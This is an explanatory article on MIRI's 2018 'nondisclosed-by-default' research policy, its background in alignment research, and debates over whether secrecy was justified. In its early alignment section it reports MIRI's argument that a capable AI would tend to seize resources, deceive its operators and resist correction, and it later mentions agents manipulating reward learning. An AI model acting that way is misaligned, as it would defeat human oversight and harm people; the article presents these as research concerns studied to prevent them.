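# MIRI's nondisclosed-by-default research policy, 2018 to its aftermath

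## What was MIRI, and what had it published before 2018?

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a small nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that has worked since the early 2000s on the dangers of very capable artificial intelligence. In November 2018 it announced that most of its new results would stay internal unless it explicitly decided to release them, a policy it called "nondisclosed-by-default". The policy applied mainly to a programme of engineering-heavy research that MIRI had begun in 2017 and largely gave up in 2020. Outsiders still know little about what it contained. MIRI's older mathematical research continued alongside it, and some of that work stayed public.

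Brian Atkins, Sabine Atkins and Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the institute in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, and it took its present name in 2013, according to the entry *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* on the EA Forum, an effective altruism discussion site. The founders at first wanted to build a self-improving AI as fast as they could, because they assumed that a greater intelligence would also have better morals. Yudkowsky came to think this assumption plainly wrong, and around 2003 the institute began to focus on how to make such an AI safe. For some years it put much of its effort into conferences and community-building. From 2013 it worked mainly on technical research. Its annual budget was still under $2 million in 2017.

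### Alignment, and why MIRI expected a catastrophe

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI able to do most of the intellectual work that humans can do. Alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue the goals its makers intend. MIRI's first research agenda, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014), called a smarter-than-human system "aligned" if it reliably pursues beneficial goals. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), written outside MIRI, uses a narrower definition, in which the agent should behave as its user intends. An agent that helps a user do intentional harm could meet the second definition but not the first.

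MIRI thought that AGI would probably be disastrous unless someone solved this problem first. The argument in the 2014 agenda does not require a malicious machine. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources, and humans are using many of the resources within reach, so a system much more capable than people would have a reason to take what they use, whatever its goal, with few exceptions. It would also have a reason to deceive its operators and resist correction, since changing its goal would make the old one less likely to be achieved. Soares and Fallenstein wrote that a sense of fairness or compassion is no more automatic in an artificial agent than a lust for power. MIRI had started out with roughly the opposite belief, that a machine so clever would see that such behavior was wrong.

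In the post that announced the nondisclosure policy, Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, explained why he doubted that the makers of such a machine could simply give it a good goal (Soares 2018). He compared training to evolution, which selected genomes for spreading genes but produced brains that want other things, such as ice cream, and that invented birth control. Gradient descent, the standard way to train neural networks, repeatedly adjusts a network's numbers to reduce its error. Soares feared that enough of this could likewise produce a system whose inner aims differ from the target its makers trained it on, and that they could get all the way to AGI without understanding what they had made. The argument rests on incentives and an analogy, and nobody in 2014 or 2018 had a smarter-than-human system to test it on. A reader who thinks trained systems will mostly pick up the goals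 of their training has a reason to reject the argument at this step.

The argument also explains why MIRI cared so much about the difference between alignment research and capabilities research, which makes AI systems more powerful whether or not it makes them safer. If powerful AI comes before alignment is solved, people will have no way to aim it. The 2014 agenda therefore included only problems that Soares and Fallenstein thought would help with aligned systems in particular, rather than intelligent systems in general. The two are not always easy to separate, since their own model of good theory, Claude Shannon's 1950 account of chess as a search through a tree of moves, helped people both understand chess programs and build them.

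### The published work, 2014 to 2017

MIRI released the agenda on 23 December 2014, under an earlier title and with six supporting papers (*Our new technical research agenda overview*, 2014). Its subject, which MIRI later named agent foundations, is how an ideal reasoner that is part of the world would think and decide. Its topics included how such a reasoner should model a world that contains it, how it should choose, and how it could trust a successor more intelligent than itself. In July 2016 MIRI added a second agenda, closer to the machine learning of the time, which was to take about half of MIRI's research time from then on, according to MIRI's *New paper* (2016).

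The best-known result of these years was a method for assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) starts from a gap in ordinary probability theory. In that theory, when A implies B, B must be at least as probable as A. Suppose the 87,653rd decimal digit of π is a 7. Then this fact follows from arithmetic, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies it, and a perfectly consistent reasoner must be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2 before doing any calculation. A person who has not worked out the digit and puts the chance of a 7 at about one in ten is breaking the rules of probability.

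They instead required something weaker than perfect consistency, which they described as a stock market. Each mathematical statement has a share that is worth one dollar if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. The reasoner's probability for a statement on a given day is the price at which it will buy or sell that share. Meanwhile, a slow process of deduction proves theorems. The prices satisfy the "logical induction criterion" if, roughly, no trader who computes its trades in polynomial time (reasonably fast) and risks only a limited sum can make unlimited profits from them.

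The digits of π show how the criterion works. Suppose the reasoner kept pricing "this digit is a 7" at 30 cents for one far-off digit after another. A simple trader could sell a share each time, pay out a dollar on about one share in ten, and make about 20 cents a share on average, indefinitely. The criterion forbids that, so the price has to settle near 10 cents unless the digits can be predicted quickly. The same reasoning shows that a logical inductor learns, for example, that "this program outputs 3" and "this program outputs 4" cannot both be true, often long before it could run the program.

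Garrabrant and colleagues gave an algorithm and proved that it meets the criterion. They called it "ultimately impractical" because it wastes computing power and behaves well only in the long run, with poor guarantees about how long that takes. The work got some notice outside MIRI's circle. In *Stuff That's Happened*, the computer scientist Aaronson told his readers about "a major 130-page paper" on a question that kept coming up on his blog.

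Soares did not mind the impracticality, because he valued the paper for what he called deconfusion, which meant making it possible to think about a topic without "continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". His example was infinity. A ten-year-old might ask how 8 plus infinity can still be infinity, and what happens if you subtract infinity from both sides. The best mathematicians of 1700 were about as confused. Georg Cantor and others later worked out concepts that give such questions clear answers, and a student can now learn them in a course. Soares saw logical induction as a small step of this kind, because it provided a theory of how to assign sane probabilities to mathematical facts, which no one could write down a few years earlier. He thought people were still as confused about terms such as "optimization", and "aiming" a mind at a task, as they had been about infinity before Cantor.

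### Publishing, and reasons not to

MIRI published all of this in the usual way for computer science. Researchers in the field, especially in machine learning, commonly put a paper on a free online archive as soon as they finish it, often before any referee has read it. Colleagues can then check the work and build on it within weeks, and the authors get credit for being first. MIRI's *New paper* (2016), the September post on logical induction, linked to the full text, pointed to early work on a public forum, and gave an address for corrections. The month before, MIRI (2016) had reported that writing up results and proposals and coordinating with other researchers had taken large parts of the first half of the year. Charities have a further reason to publish, since donors and colleagues have little else to judge them by. Soares granted that people naturally assume a research nonprofit does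 its good by publishing regularly.

The case against publishing rests on the idea of an information hazard, a term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines it as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. A working recipe for a nerve agent is one example. Bostrom presented his survey as a counterpoint to what he saw as a common presumption in favour of knowledge and of uncovering it. For MIRI, the hazard would be an insight about alignment that also helped someone build AGI sooner, before anyone knew how to align it.

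MIRI worried that publishing its research could be dangerous well before 2018. Anna Salamon, a board member quoted by Soares, recalled that the institute "tried paranoidly" to make sure that logical induction was not dangerous before releasing it. MIRI did publish that paper, but in 2018 it made nondisclosure the default for new research.

### The strategy update of April 2017

The change began with MIRI's blog post of 30 April 2017, *2017 Updates and Strategy*, which reported that senior staff now thought AGI likely to come sooner than they had believed. They cited the money and talent flowing into AI, and laboratories such as DeepMind and OpenAI that openly named AGI as their goal. Another reason was that AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, had surpassed the best professionals without a great conceptual advance. The shift was modest, as staff disagreed among themselves and their combined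 estimate still gave a medium-to-high probability that AGI would not arrive by 2035.

If AGI was nearer, it was more likely to resemble the machine learning of the time, so MIRI wanted to work on ideas relevant to such systems. It also announced some new safety research, which it called "very preliminary and exploratory", and was unsure whether the results might also advance capabilities. It planned to keep this work private until at least late 2017, when it would reconsider. MIRI did not want to bring AGI even slightly closer, and it wanted to spare researchers from having to weigh the safety of each new result. It gave both reasons again in 2018. In a footnote, MIRI endorsed a general norm that research groups should, when in doubt, lean towards keeping private any results that might hasten AGI. It added that writing papers takes researchers' time, but that the benefits often outweigh this.

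So secrecy in 2017 was a temporary measure for one exploratory programme. MIRI had done some private work before and said that it would now do more. It warned readers to expect less in public. On a scale from 1 (limited) to 5 (sizable), it had rated its progress on logical uncertainty and related problems at 5 in both 2015 and 2016, and Soares forecast a 2 for 2017. MIRI still published papers. In July 2017, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) presented the logical induction criterion again in a shorter form.

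MIRI also began to look for a different kind of employee. Until then it had sought unusual mathematicians who could work alone on barely defined problems. On the day of the update, MIRI (2017) also advertised for software engineers, who according to the update would build prototypes of safety ideas related to machine learning and test them quickly. Good programmers are much easier to find than people who can invent a theory of logical uncertainty, so the new work gave MIRI a way to grow. In its December fundraiser, MIRI (2017) introduced its first engineering hires, including Jesse Liptrap, who had spent four years on Google's Knowledge Graph. It hoped to add around ten research staff in two years, mostly engineers, and expected its budget to rise from roughly $1.9 million in 2017 to $3.5 million in 2019. It also warned donors that most things it tried would not work.

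The fundraiser post hints at where MIRI's thinking on secrecy was going. MIRI wrote that it aimed to share new insights with leading or up-and-coming AI developers, a much smaller audience than the public. It also listed "research closure" next to good operational security among the things an AGI project would need to be adequate. In March 2018, MIRI's *2018 research plans and predictions* (2018) again scored the institute's progress field by field, but the scores left out any research that MIRI did not expect to make public soon.

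### Timeline, 2017 to 2024

Several of these dates come from Rice's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, a wiki page that Issa Rice began.

- **April 2017:** MIRI announces new exploratory research, to stay private at least until late in the year, and advertises for software engineers.
- **December 2017:** MIRI introduces its first engineering hires.
- **November 2018:** MIRI announces the nondisclosed-by-default policy. In the same year its researchers publish *Embedded Agency*, a public introduction to the problems of agent foundations.
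- **February 2020:** Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on AI risk, grants MIRI $7.7 million over two years, its largest grant up to then.
- **December 2020:** MIRI reports that the research push begun in 2017 has "largely failed".
- **November 2021:** MIRI begins to publish long discussions between its staff and other researchers about AI risk.
- **2023:** Malo Bourgon becomes chief executive and Soares becomes president. MIRI turns towards policy and public communication.
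- **January 2024:** MIRI publishes a strategy that is likely to put policy and communication ahead of research.
- **June 2024:** The agent foundations team, including Scott Garrabrant, leaves MIRI to work independently.

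## What did the policy say, and whose work did it cover?

MIRI announced the policy on 22 November 2018, in a post in which Soares also explained deconfusion and invited software engineers to apply for jobs. He wrote that most results found at MIRI would from then on "remain internal-only unless there is an explicit decision to release those results". Such a decision would usually be based on "a specific anticipated safety upside", meaning a particular way that releasing the result was expected to make AI safer.

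Researchers in the field usually publish a finished result unless someone has a reason to withhold it, but MIRI's policy was to withhold results unless someone had a reason to release them. For example, a university group would publish a theorem that looked harmless and mildly interesting but had no obvious use for AI safety. MIRI would usually keep it private, even though nobody had found anything wrong with it.

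Soares expected MIRI to release its findings eventually, because otherwise they could not affect how anyone builds AI, so the rule was not a permanent ban. The word "usually" also allowed for release on other grounds, though he listed none. The headline of Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) was an exaggeration, since MIRI kept publishing some of its work throughout. The article quoted Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, who thought the step useful if only because other researchers would see how it turned out.

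The policy covered most of MIRI's research and had no end date, whereas the temporary secrecy of 2017 had applied to one exploratory programme. Soares did not specify which research was excluded, or divide it up by programme. In a newsletter four days later, MIRI (2018) described the decision more broadly, as one to "default to nondisclosure on new results". An outsider could not have worked out from the wording alone what would stay public. The same newsletter announced that all of *Embedded Agency* was now online, along with a set of mathematical exercises for newcomers.

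MIRI publicly acknowledged that the undisclosed research existed. In the announcement, Soares outlined the new programme's themes and named the programming language that much of its code used, but said MIRI would not share the technical details any time soon.

### From discovery to release

For example, an engineer at MIRI in 2019 who had an idea for making a machine's reasoning easier to inspect could, under the policy, tell colleagues right away. Before the policy, she might have hesitated, wondering whether the idea could also help someone build AGI sooner. Soares wanted researchers to check for that risk before sharing an idea widely, but no longer before sharing it inside MIRI, partly because he thought they would think more freely. He did not say whether every colleague would hear of such an idea.

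After that, nothing further happens by default. Soares warned of "potentially very long delays", since it can take a long time to see where an insight leads. He gave no date or interval for revisiting the idea.

MIRI could release the idea if doing so had a specific safety benefit. Soares said he would also be more willing to share MIRI's work once the idea had matured enough for other people to understand it readily, or earlier if a project that MIRI trusted asked for it. Such a project would need a commitment to the common good, a strong interest in deconfusion and an adequate "security mindset", which is roughly the habit of looking for ways a system could fail.

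Soares wanted MIRI to be able to choose an audience for each finding it released, whether that was the general public, other safety groups that kept their own work closed, or groups with a strong commitment to security and the common good. He also invited outside researchers who cared about the same problems to get in touch and consider joining the team. He acknowledged that waiting to release a finding would leave other people less time to build on it, and that they might waste effort rediscovering it.

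The policy left a large gap because Soares did not say who would decide whether to disclose a result. It could have been him, a committee or the researcher who had the idea, and he did not say what would happen if they disagreed. He came closest in a footnote about the closed research retreats that MIRI had already tried, which said that ideas from them would go no further "except perhaps after some lengthy and irritating bureaucratic process and with everyone's active support". That sounds half like a joke, and it describes only the retreats, not MIRI's results in general.

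Work could also go unpublished because writing it up was a low priority, as one of Soares's own results shows. While working mostly on the new research, he found a solution to the original version of the "tiling agents" problem, the agent foundations puzzle about trusting a successor. He said a paper would be out soon, "or, at least, eventually", since he was not putting much time into writing papers. By late 2019 he had still not published it. He evidently did not think the result too dangerous to release, so a missing paper from these years is weak evidence that MIRI had found something hazardous.

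Soares expected the policy to have substantial drawbacks. MIRI would have fewer chances to try out collaborations and so to find good researchers, though it would work hard to make up for some of this loss. It would get less useful feedback from visitors and people working elsewhere, and donors would find it harder to tell whether the work deserved their money. Keeping secrets also takes effort and has social drawbacks. Researchers elsewhere would not hear about useful ideas early, but he was not very worried about that. He thought MIRI would probably suffer the remaining drawbacks in full. They were the reason it had not adopted such a policy for most of its research years earlier, when it was more constrained by funding and put more weight on outreach.

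### Researchers who worked in public

The clearest exception was Evan Hubinger, who joined MIRI in 2019 after an internship at OpenAI. He worked on inner alignment, which means preventing the mismatch Soares feared between a trained system's aims and its training target. In *What I'll be doing at MIRI* (Hubinger, 2019), he wrote that his research would remain "public by default" and that he and MIRI had agreed this was "a reasonable exception". He believed strongly in working with the rest of the field, which he thought required sharing research.

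Hubinger would first review possible harms, then try to publish whatever he did not believe posed a meaningful risk. This reversed the burden of proof in MIRI's general policy. He would publish the harmless but not very useful theorem, which that policy would keep inside MIRI.

A comment under Hubinger's post described a much more relaxed policy than the 2018 announcement had. The commenter wrote that if all the researchers in a programme think it should obviously be public, then it should be, and "that doesn't require a bunch of bureaucracy". The commenter said the policy was there "to enable researchers", who would find it useful when part of them felt uneasy about publishing.

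Soares probably wrote this comment. In its December 2019 fundraising post, MIRI (2019) took pride in minimizing bureaucracy and respecting its researchers' own judgment, and added that "Nate recently expressed similar thoughts about how we do nondisclosure-by-default". The comment closely matches this description in content and timing, though that does not prove he wrote it.

If Soares did write the comment, the executive director had at least partly answered the question of who decides. The researchers involved could release their work if they all thought it obviously safe, without first naming a specific benefit. This is easier to satisfy than the 2018 rule, but one uneasy colleague might be enough to keep a programme closed. The commenter also warned that because machine learning rewards people for publishing, many of them would decide that their work was "obviously safe" when the evidence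 did not support it. The policy therefore relied on the judgment of researchers whom the commenter expected to be biased towards publishing, and was meant to correct this bias by making it socially comfortable not to publish.

Another commenter was pleased that Hubinger would keep writing in public, and repeated advice written for a friend looking for work in alignment. According to this advice, people who accept the wrong secret may "go the way of MIRI" and find it too much effort to talk to outsiders at all, for fear of revealing something by accident. Hubinger's exception spared him much of this problem, at least for his own research.

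Commenting on a review of the field's work in 2019, Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician whose research MIRI funded, said that the policy had no direct effect on her. She had used her own judgment about what to publish before MIRI adopted it, and continued to do so. She made the vast majority of her work public, limited only by the time it took to write up, and what she kept back was mostly undeveloped early ideas. She did not pursue lines of research that she thought would increase risk.

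Kosoy's method avoids most decisions about secrecy by ruling out some research from the start. MIRI adopted its policy partly so that researchers wouldn't have to do this. They could follow an idea first and worry about publication later, which mattered because some of the most valuable ideas might be close to the dangerous ones.

### What MIRI published from 2018 to 2020

MIRI went on publishing research of several kinds. The main items named in its newsletter of November 2018, its fundraising post of 2019 and its year-end update, MIRI (2020), include:

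- *Embedded Agency* (Garrabrant and Demski, 2018): the introduction to agent foundations, which they expanded in 2020.
- *Fixed Point Exercises* (Garrabrant, 2018): practice in a piece of mathematics that he thought people entering agent foundations should know.
- *Risks from Learned Optimization* (Hubinger and four co-authors, 2019): a detailed account of the inner alignment problem.
- *Thoughts on Human Models* (Garrabrant and Kumar, 2019): a case for approaches to alignment that work without an AI having models of people.
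- *Alignment Research Field Guide* (2019): advice for people and groups starting out in the field.
- *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019): how a learning system can avoid traps with a little help.
- *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Soares and Levinstein): a paper on decision theory, presented in 2017 and accepted by *The Journal of Philosophy* by the end of 2019.
- Cartesian frames (Garrabrant, 2020): a way to describe agents without assuming a fixed boundary between an agent and its environment.
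- Infra-Bayesianism (Kosoy and Appel, 2020): a theory of how to reason when the truth may not be among the hypotheses that one is able to consider.
- *Radical Probabilism* (Demski, 2020): an explanation of logical induction and of the change in outlook that Demski drew from it.
- *An Overview of 11 Proposals for Building Safe Advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020): a comparison of the leading plans for aligning systems built with the methods of the time.
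- *Pitfalls of Learning a Reward Function Online* (Armstrong and three DeepMind researchers, 2020): how an agent can manipulate the process that is meant to teach it its goal.

Some of this work mattered a good deal to MIRI. *Risks from Learned Optimization* came out before its lead author, Hubinger, joined the staff. Garrabrant thought it about as important as *Embedded Agency* for explaining the main difficulties in alignment. MIRI was "extremely happy" about the conversations and new research that the paper had started elsewhere, and said that producing it had also clarified MIRI's own thinking. Soares had agreed to forgo such benefits for most of MIRI's work, but here MIRI got them on a subject close to its main concerns.

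In December 2020 MIRI explained that it had been running many other research programmes alongside the directions begun in 2017, and that most of this work was also nondisclosed by default. The list therefore doesn't show a clean division between secret engineering and published mathematics. MIRI added that, as a rule, its public work was "unrepresentative of our research as a whole", and it had given a similar caution the year before.

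MIRI did not say how large the hidden part was. In December 2019 it expected to have a research team of 20 by February 2020. Nearly all the write-ups in its 2020 update came from five people and their collaborators: Garrabrant, Demski, Hubinger, Kosoy and Stuart Armstrong, a research associate who worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. MIRI had asked only some of its researchers for highlights, so others may have published too. Still, much of the team seems to have published little or nothing that year.

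## Could research on alignment have helped build dangerous AI?

One of MIRI's reasons for secrecy was that a good theory of alignment might also help people build AGI before anyone could align it. Soares made this case informally in the 2018 announcement. He said he was only describing how he thought about the decision, and did not expect to persuade every rational reader. Set out as premises, his argument is roughly this:

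1. If MIRI's research succeeds, it will produce general concepts for thinking about reasoning and optimization, and other people will be able to learn them.
2. Some of those concepts might help people make AI more capable as well as helping them align it.
3. When researchers find an insight, they usually cannot tell whether it will have this effect.
4. Hastening AGI before anyone can align it would do far more harm than the prompt release of one result would do good.
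5. MIRI can publish a private result later, but it cannot take back a published one.
6. As time passes, MIRI will get better at telling which results are dangerous.

If all of this is true, MIRI should usually keep a new result private for a while. Soares only hinted at the difficulty of taking results back when he wrote about preserving options. Nonlinear, an incubator for projects meant to improve the long-term future, included the point in its reading notes on information hazards: it is much easier to disclose a secret than to make it secret again.

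The harm from hastening AGI depends partly on how hard alignment is. Thomas Kwa, who worked at MIRI from September 2022 to September 2023, explained this with a graph in *Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience* (Bird Concept, Kwa and Raemon, 2023), a dialogue on the discussion site LessWrong. One axis shows progress towards AGI and the other progress on alignment. Some research advances both a lot, while other research advances alignment a little and capabilities hardly at all. If alignment is fairly easy, research that advances both may solve it before AGI arrives. If alignment is very hard, the same research brings AGI closer and leaves most of the problem unsolved. MIRI thought alignment was very hard, so it had more reason than most groups to worry that its research would hasten AGI.

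Some people in the field think that sharing information can make AI safer even when it also helps capabilities. *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* defends this view for information about what existing systems can and cannot do, including design details that might slightly improve on the best available systems. The post concedes that sharing such information may attract more investment, but argues that it still significantly reduces the risk from powerful AI. This argument concerns systems people can already examine, so it doesn't settle whether to share a new theory.

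### Interval arithmetic and probability theory

Soares used two analogies to explain how a theory of alignment might or might not affect capabilities. One was interval arithmetic, a way of tracking rounding errors. Computers store most numbers only approximately, so an ordinary square-root routine takes one number and returns one number that may be slightly wrong. In interval arithmetic, the routine takes lower and upper bounds on the input and returns lower and upper bounds on its square root. For example, if the input lies between 3.9 and 4.1, its square root lies between 1.97 and 2.03.

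Developing interval arithmetic takes careful thought about errors. It makes calculations safer but not faster, so discovering it carries no risk of speeding up the matrix multiplications that neural networks rely on. If MIRI's insights turned out to be similar, Soares thought MIRI should spread them as widely as possible, especially once they were easy to explain.

His other analogy was probability theory. Probability theory alone cannot identify photographs of cats, and a programmer can build a neural network that does so without thinking much about probability. But probability and statistics were central to the discovery of machine learning, and researchers still use them to think about their algorithms. If MIRI's insights were like this, publishing them could open up new directions for capabilities research, as Shannon's account of chess did for chess programs. Soares was much less sure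 that wide distribution would do good in that case.

Soares found both outcomes plausible. He also thought that the nature of deconfusion makes it very hard to predict which other ideas an insight will unlock. The history of probability supports him, because the mathematicians who first calculated the odds in dice games could not have foreseen image recognition. But that development took about three centuries and the work of a great many people. An effect that slow would be no reason for MIRI to keep a result private in 2018. Soares's argument depended on a shorter delay, and he did write about ideas that might follow an insight by five or ten years.

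Soares conceded that the worry would be weaker if deep learning was already close to producing AGI. New theory would then have little time to influence capabilities research, and most of its value would come from applying it directly to deep-learning systems. But MIRI's staff disagreed about when AGI would arrive, and Soares did not want a policy that was safe only if AGI came soon.

This concession is awkward for MIRI, because its 2017 change of strategy began with shorter AGI timelines. If AGI is nearer, publishing a theory is less dangerous, and delaying publication does more harm because other researchers have less time to use the result. MIRI's shift on timelines, though modest, therefore weakened this reason for secrecy.

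### When is it worth waiting?

The decision to publish a result depends on how likely it is to be dangerous. In an invented example, publishing brings 1 unit of benefit but also does 20 units of harm if the result is dangerous. If the probability of danger is *q*, publishing now is worth 1 − 20*q* units on average.

If MIRI instead waits, the delay halves the benefit, but MIRI learns for certain whether the result is dangerous. It then publishes only if the result is safe, which has probability 1 − *q*, so waiting is worth 0.5(1 − *q*).

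If *q* is 10%, publishing now is worth −1 and waiting is worth 0.45, so MIRI should wait. If *q* is 2%, publishing now is worth 0.6 and waiting is worth 0.49, so MIRI should publish. The two options are equally good when 1 − 20*q* = 0.5 − 0.5*q*, so *q* is about 2.6%.

Suppose MIRI waits but learns nothing. Publishing then is worth 0.5 − 20*q*, because it brings half the benefit at the same risk. This is always half a unit worse than publishing at once. If MIRI never publishes, it gets 0, the same as if it had decided that at the start.

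| Chance of danger (*q*) | Publish now | Wait and learn | Wait, learn nothing, publish | Never publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 2% | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 5% | 0 | 0.48 | −0.50 | 0 |
| 10% | −1.00 | 0.45 | −1.50 | 0 |

So waiting without learning is never better than both publishing now and never publishing. This remains true if the delay halves the harm as well as the benefit, because waiting is then worth 0.5(1 − 20*q*), which is always between the values of the other two options. Uncertainty about danger therefore justifies a delay only if MIRI also expects to learn something.

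MIRI would also have to learn quite a lot during the delay. Suppose *q* is 10% and MIRI's review after the delay catches only some of the dangerous results, while the rest look safe and are published. In this example, waiting beats never publishing only if the review catches more than about 77% of the dangerous results. That is a demanding standard for research whose consequences Soares thought were very hard to predict.

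Soares thought it obvious that MIRI would be better able to make these decisions later. By then, MIRI's staff might have developed an idea far enough to see what it could be used for. Researchers elsewhere might have published the same idea, so that keeping it secret no longer mattered, or AI might have developed in a direction that made the idea irrelevant.

However, secrecy also stops researchers from learning by showing an idea to people who might see what is wrong with it. In *Strong Infohazard Norms Lead To Predictable Failure Modes*, Beren (2023) makes this his fundamental criticism of how people apply the idea of information hazards in practice. Kwa's project is an example, though it started years after the 2018 policy. Late in the project, his team talked to an outsider who pointed out so many problems that Kwa would have left earlier had he known of them. The main problem was that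 the team's ideas were too similar to those of other computer scientists for many easy discoveries to remain. This similarity also matters for judging how dangerous the ideas were, because secrecy protects little if other people are likely to have the same ideas.

Donald Hobson suggested a shorter delay in a comment on Bensinger (2018), *On MIRI's new research directions*, the LessWrong post that linked to the announcement. He thought MIRI should put its work online, even as rough notes, once it understood an area well enough to be confident that the work was safe. He reasoned that many of the people who would make the breakthroughs were probably not researchers yet. Someone who might join MIRI in five years could read the notes in the meantime and arrive having already thought about the right problems. If he was right, waiting would do more harm than Soares allowed for, since Soares mostly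 considered what existing researchers would lose.

### Useless today, dangerous later

Soares also argued that sharing MIRI's research would not help other people much, because machine learning researchers had no practical use for logical induction or MIRI's decision theory. He wrote that the new optimization algorithms MIRI was investigating would not be sorting pictures of cats any time soon. This seems to conflict with the fear that the research might speed up AGI, because it is hard to see how publishing a result nobody can use could be dangerous.

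The two claims are consistent if they concern different times. Soares compared MIRI's research to the notebooks of Michael Faraday, who recorded his discoveries about electromagnetism in hundreds of pages of notes and diagrams. Few scientists at the time would have gained much by reading them, but James Clerk Maxwell turned Faraday's work into a few equations that others could learn. In the same way, an idea that was useless to practitioners in 2018 could become important to them in 2028, and they would already have it if MIRI had published it in 2018.

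The claim that the research was not yet useful supports waiting, because other researchers lose little when MIRI holds back a result they can do little with today. Suppose that a delay reduces the benefit in the invented example by only a tenth, instead of half. Waiting is then worth 0.9(1 − *q*), and it beats publishing now whenever the chance of danger is above about 0.5%.

The reply creates a problem for the eventual release. Soares wanted to share MIRI's ideas once they had matured into something clear and general, as Maxwell's equations were, but a theory of optimization would also be most useful to capabilities researchers in that form. By then MIRI might know better what its ideas could do, and it could choose who received them, but the danger would remain.

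Before it had the policy, MIRI had to decide whether logical induction was safe to release. Salamon said MIRI's check for danger would look absurd to someone who did not share its outlook, because the theory involved only a moderate amount of mathematics and no practical engineering. MIRI had done something similar with timeless decision theory, an earlier account of rational choice, which she called an even more extreme example. Salamon did not describe the check, so outsiders don't know who carried it out or what finding would have stopped the release.

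MIRI's announcement of logical induction, available as the AI Safety Fundamentals podcast episode *Logical Induction (Blog Post)*, describes a reasoner guessing whether a program has a bug before anyone has proved it. A fast and reliable way to make such guesses would help anyone who builds software, including AI, so there was at least some reason to check whether the research could help build dangerous AI. The published algorithm is far too slow for this use, and Soares wrote two years later that machine learning researchers were not using it. MIRI's decision to publish therefore looks correct, although two years is a short time in which to judge effects that may take five or ten.

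Logical induction also shows that MIRI could have kept checking each result and publishing the ones that passed. Soares disliked this approach partly because he thought worrying about whether a result could be published made researchers hold back from having ideas, which is a separate argument for secrecy.

### Would a small group's secrets matter?

Many people in AI believe they have a private idea about how to build AGI, and some of them have done impressive work. Almost all of these ideas come to nothing, so an outsider should assume that any new one is very unlikely to matter unless there is evidence that it is different. MIRI had published mathematics and decision theory, but it had never built a leading AI system. By this reasoning, the chance that its secrets were dangerous was far too low to justify waiting.

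Beren thought people should call an idea hazardous only if they have strong empirical evidence that it advances capabilities by more than the median paper at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and that it works on real systems at scale. The idea should also be new to the field and have no implications for safety. Logical induction and nearly everything else MIRI worked on would not count as hazardous under this standard, because MIRI chose its problems for their implications for safety and had no large systems to test its ideas on.

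The best reply is that MIRI's argument required only some chance of finding a piece of the secret of AGI that other people would later use, not the whole secret. A commenter who disagreed with Beren compared machine learning systems to aircraft, and AGI to a rocket that nobody has invented yet. Rocket fuel would be an important step towards the rocket but would not improve the aircraft. If AGI requires new ideas, a test based on existing systems could therefore miss the most important ones.

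This reply answers the objection, but it also implies a smaller danger. MIRI's files are more likely to contain a partial result than a complete recipe, but publishing a partial result would hasten AGI by less. If a dangerous result in the invented example does 5 units of harm instead of 20, publishing now is better than waiting as long as the chance of danger is below about 11%.

The idea would also have to reach people who could use it. The same commenter noted that nobody listens when an unknown person names the next big idea in AI, even if that person is right. Most machine learning researchers paid little attention to MIRI, but Kwa, whose team worked with Soares, described a less direct route. The fear was that Soares and Yudkowsky had a way of thinking that helped with both alignment and capabilities research. If the team discussed its work with other alignment researchers, this way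 of thinking might spread among them and then to OpenAI, where it would speed up capabilities research.

In the comments under the dialogue, a member of the team put rough numbers on this fear. The commenter gave a 15% chance that the way of thinking was useful. If it was, the chance that it would spread was perhaps 15% if the team was careful, and 50% if the team talked to many people without publishing. The overall chance was therefore about 2.5% to 7.5%. The commenter stressed that the numbers were very rough, and that it is hard to tell a 10% chance from a 1% chance in such cases. In the invented example, publishing now loses 1 unit if the chance is 10% and gains 0.8 if it is 1%, so people who agree about everything else could reasonably reach opposite decisions.

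Kwa concluded that his team had been "overly cautious" and had lacked the evidence to justify its fear. He thought its ideas were probably not very dangerous, since the team was stuck. He also thought a sudden breakthrough was unlikely, so the team could have worked in public until its results became impressive and only then gone private. Soares's plan was nearly the opposite, to keep ideas private while they were immature. Kwa's plan makes sense if dangerous ideas look impressive before they do any harm. If Soares was right that nobody can recognize them early, the important groundwork might already be public by the time the team stopped publishing. Jeremy Gillen, who joined the same team in 2023, found its secrecy requirements basically reasonable.

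### What deep learning's later course suggests

How dangerous MIRI's ideas could be depends on whether AGI requires new fundamental insights. A commenter called rk raised this under Bensinger's post in 2018, contrasting the "MIRI view" with that of Paul Christiano, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI. If intelligence requires many deep insights, and safety requires similar ones, researchers should share them cautiously. If people can build AGI with existing methods, research on aligning those systems might contribute nothing to the kind of AGI MIRI had in mind. The commenter thought someone unsure between the two views could support both kinds of work and keep only the research into deep insights private.

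Progress since then has fitted Christiano's side of this contrast better. A commenter in the discussion of *The problem with infohazards as a concept* argued that deep learning took LessWrong by surprise. In the commenter's view, progress had come mostly from more computing power and data, with some improvements in algorithms, and theory still had not caught up. Logic, provability and self-improvement, which people on LessWrong had considered very important, had played little part. If that is right, publishing more research on these subjects would probably have done little to speed up progress.

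Yudkowsky conceded part of this in a discussion with the AI researcher Richard Ngo, one of the long discussions that MIRI began to publish in 2021. He called the success of OpenAI's GPT language models "some evidence for the Dario viewpoint", referring to Dario Amodei, a co-founder of Anthropic, who he thought had made something like an advance prediction of it. Yudkowsky was still not convinced that scaling a GPT model to 300 trillion parameters and training it on 10 trillion samples would be enough to reach human-level performance.

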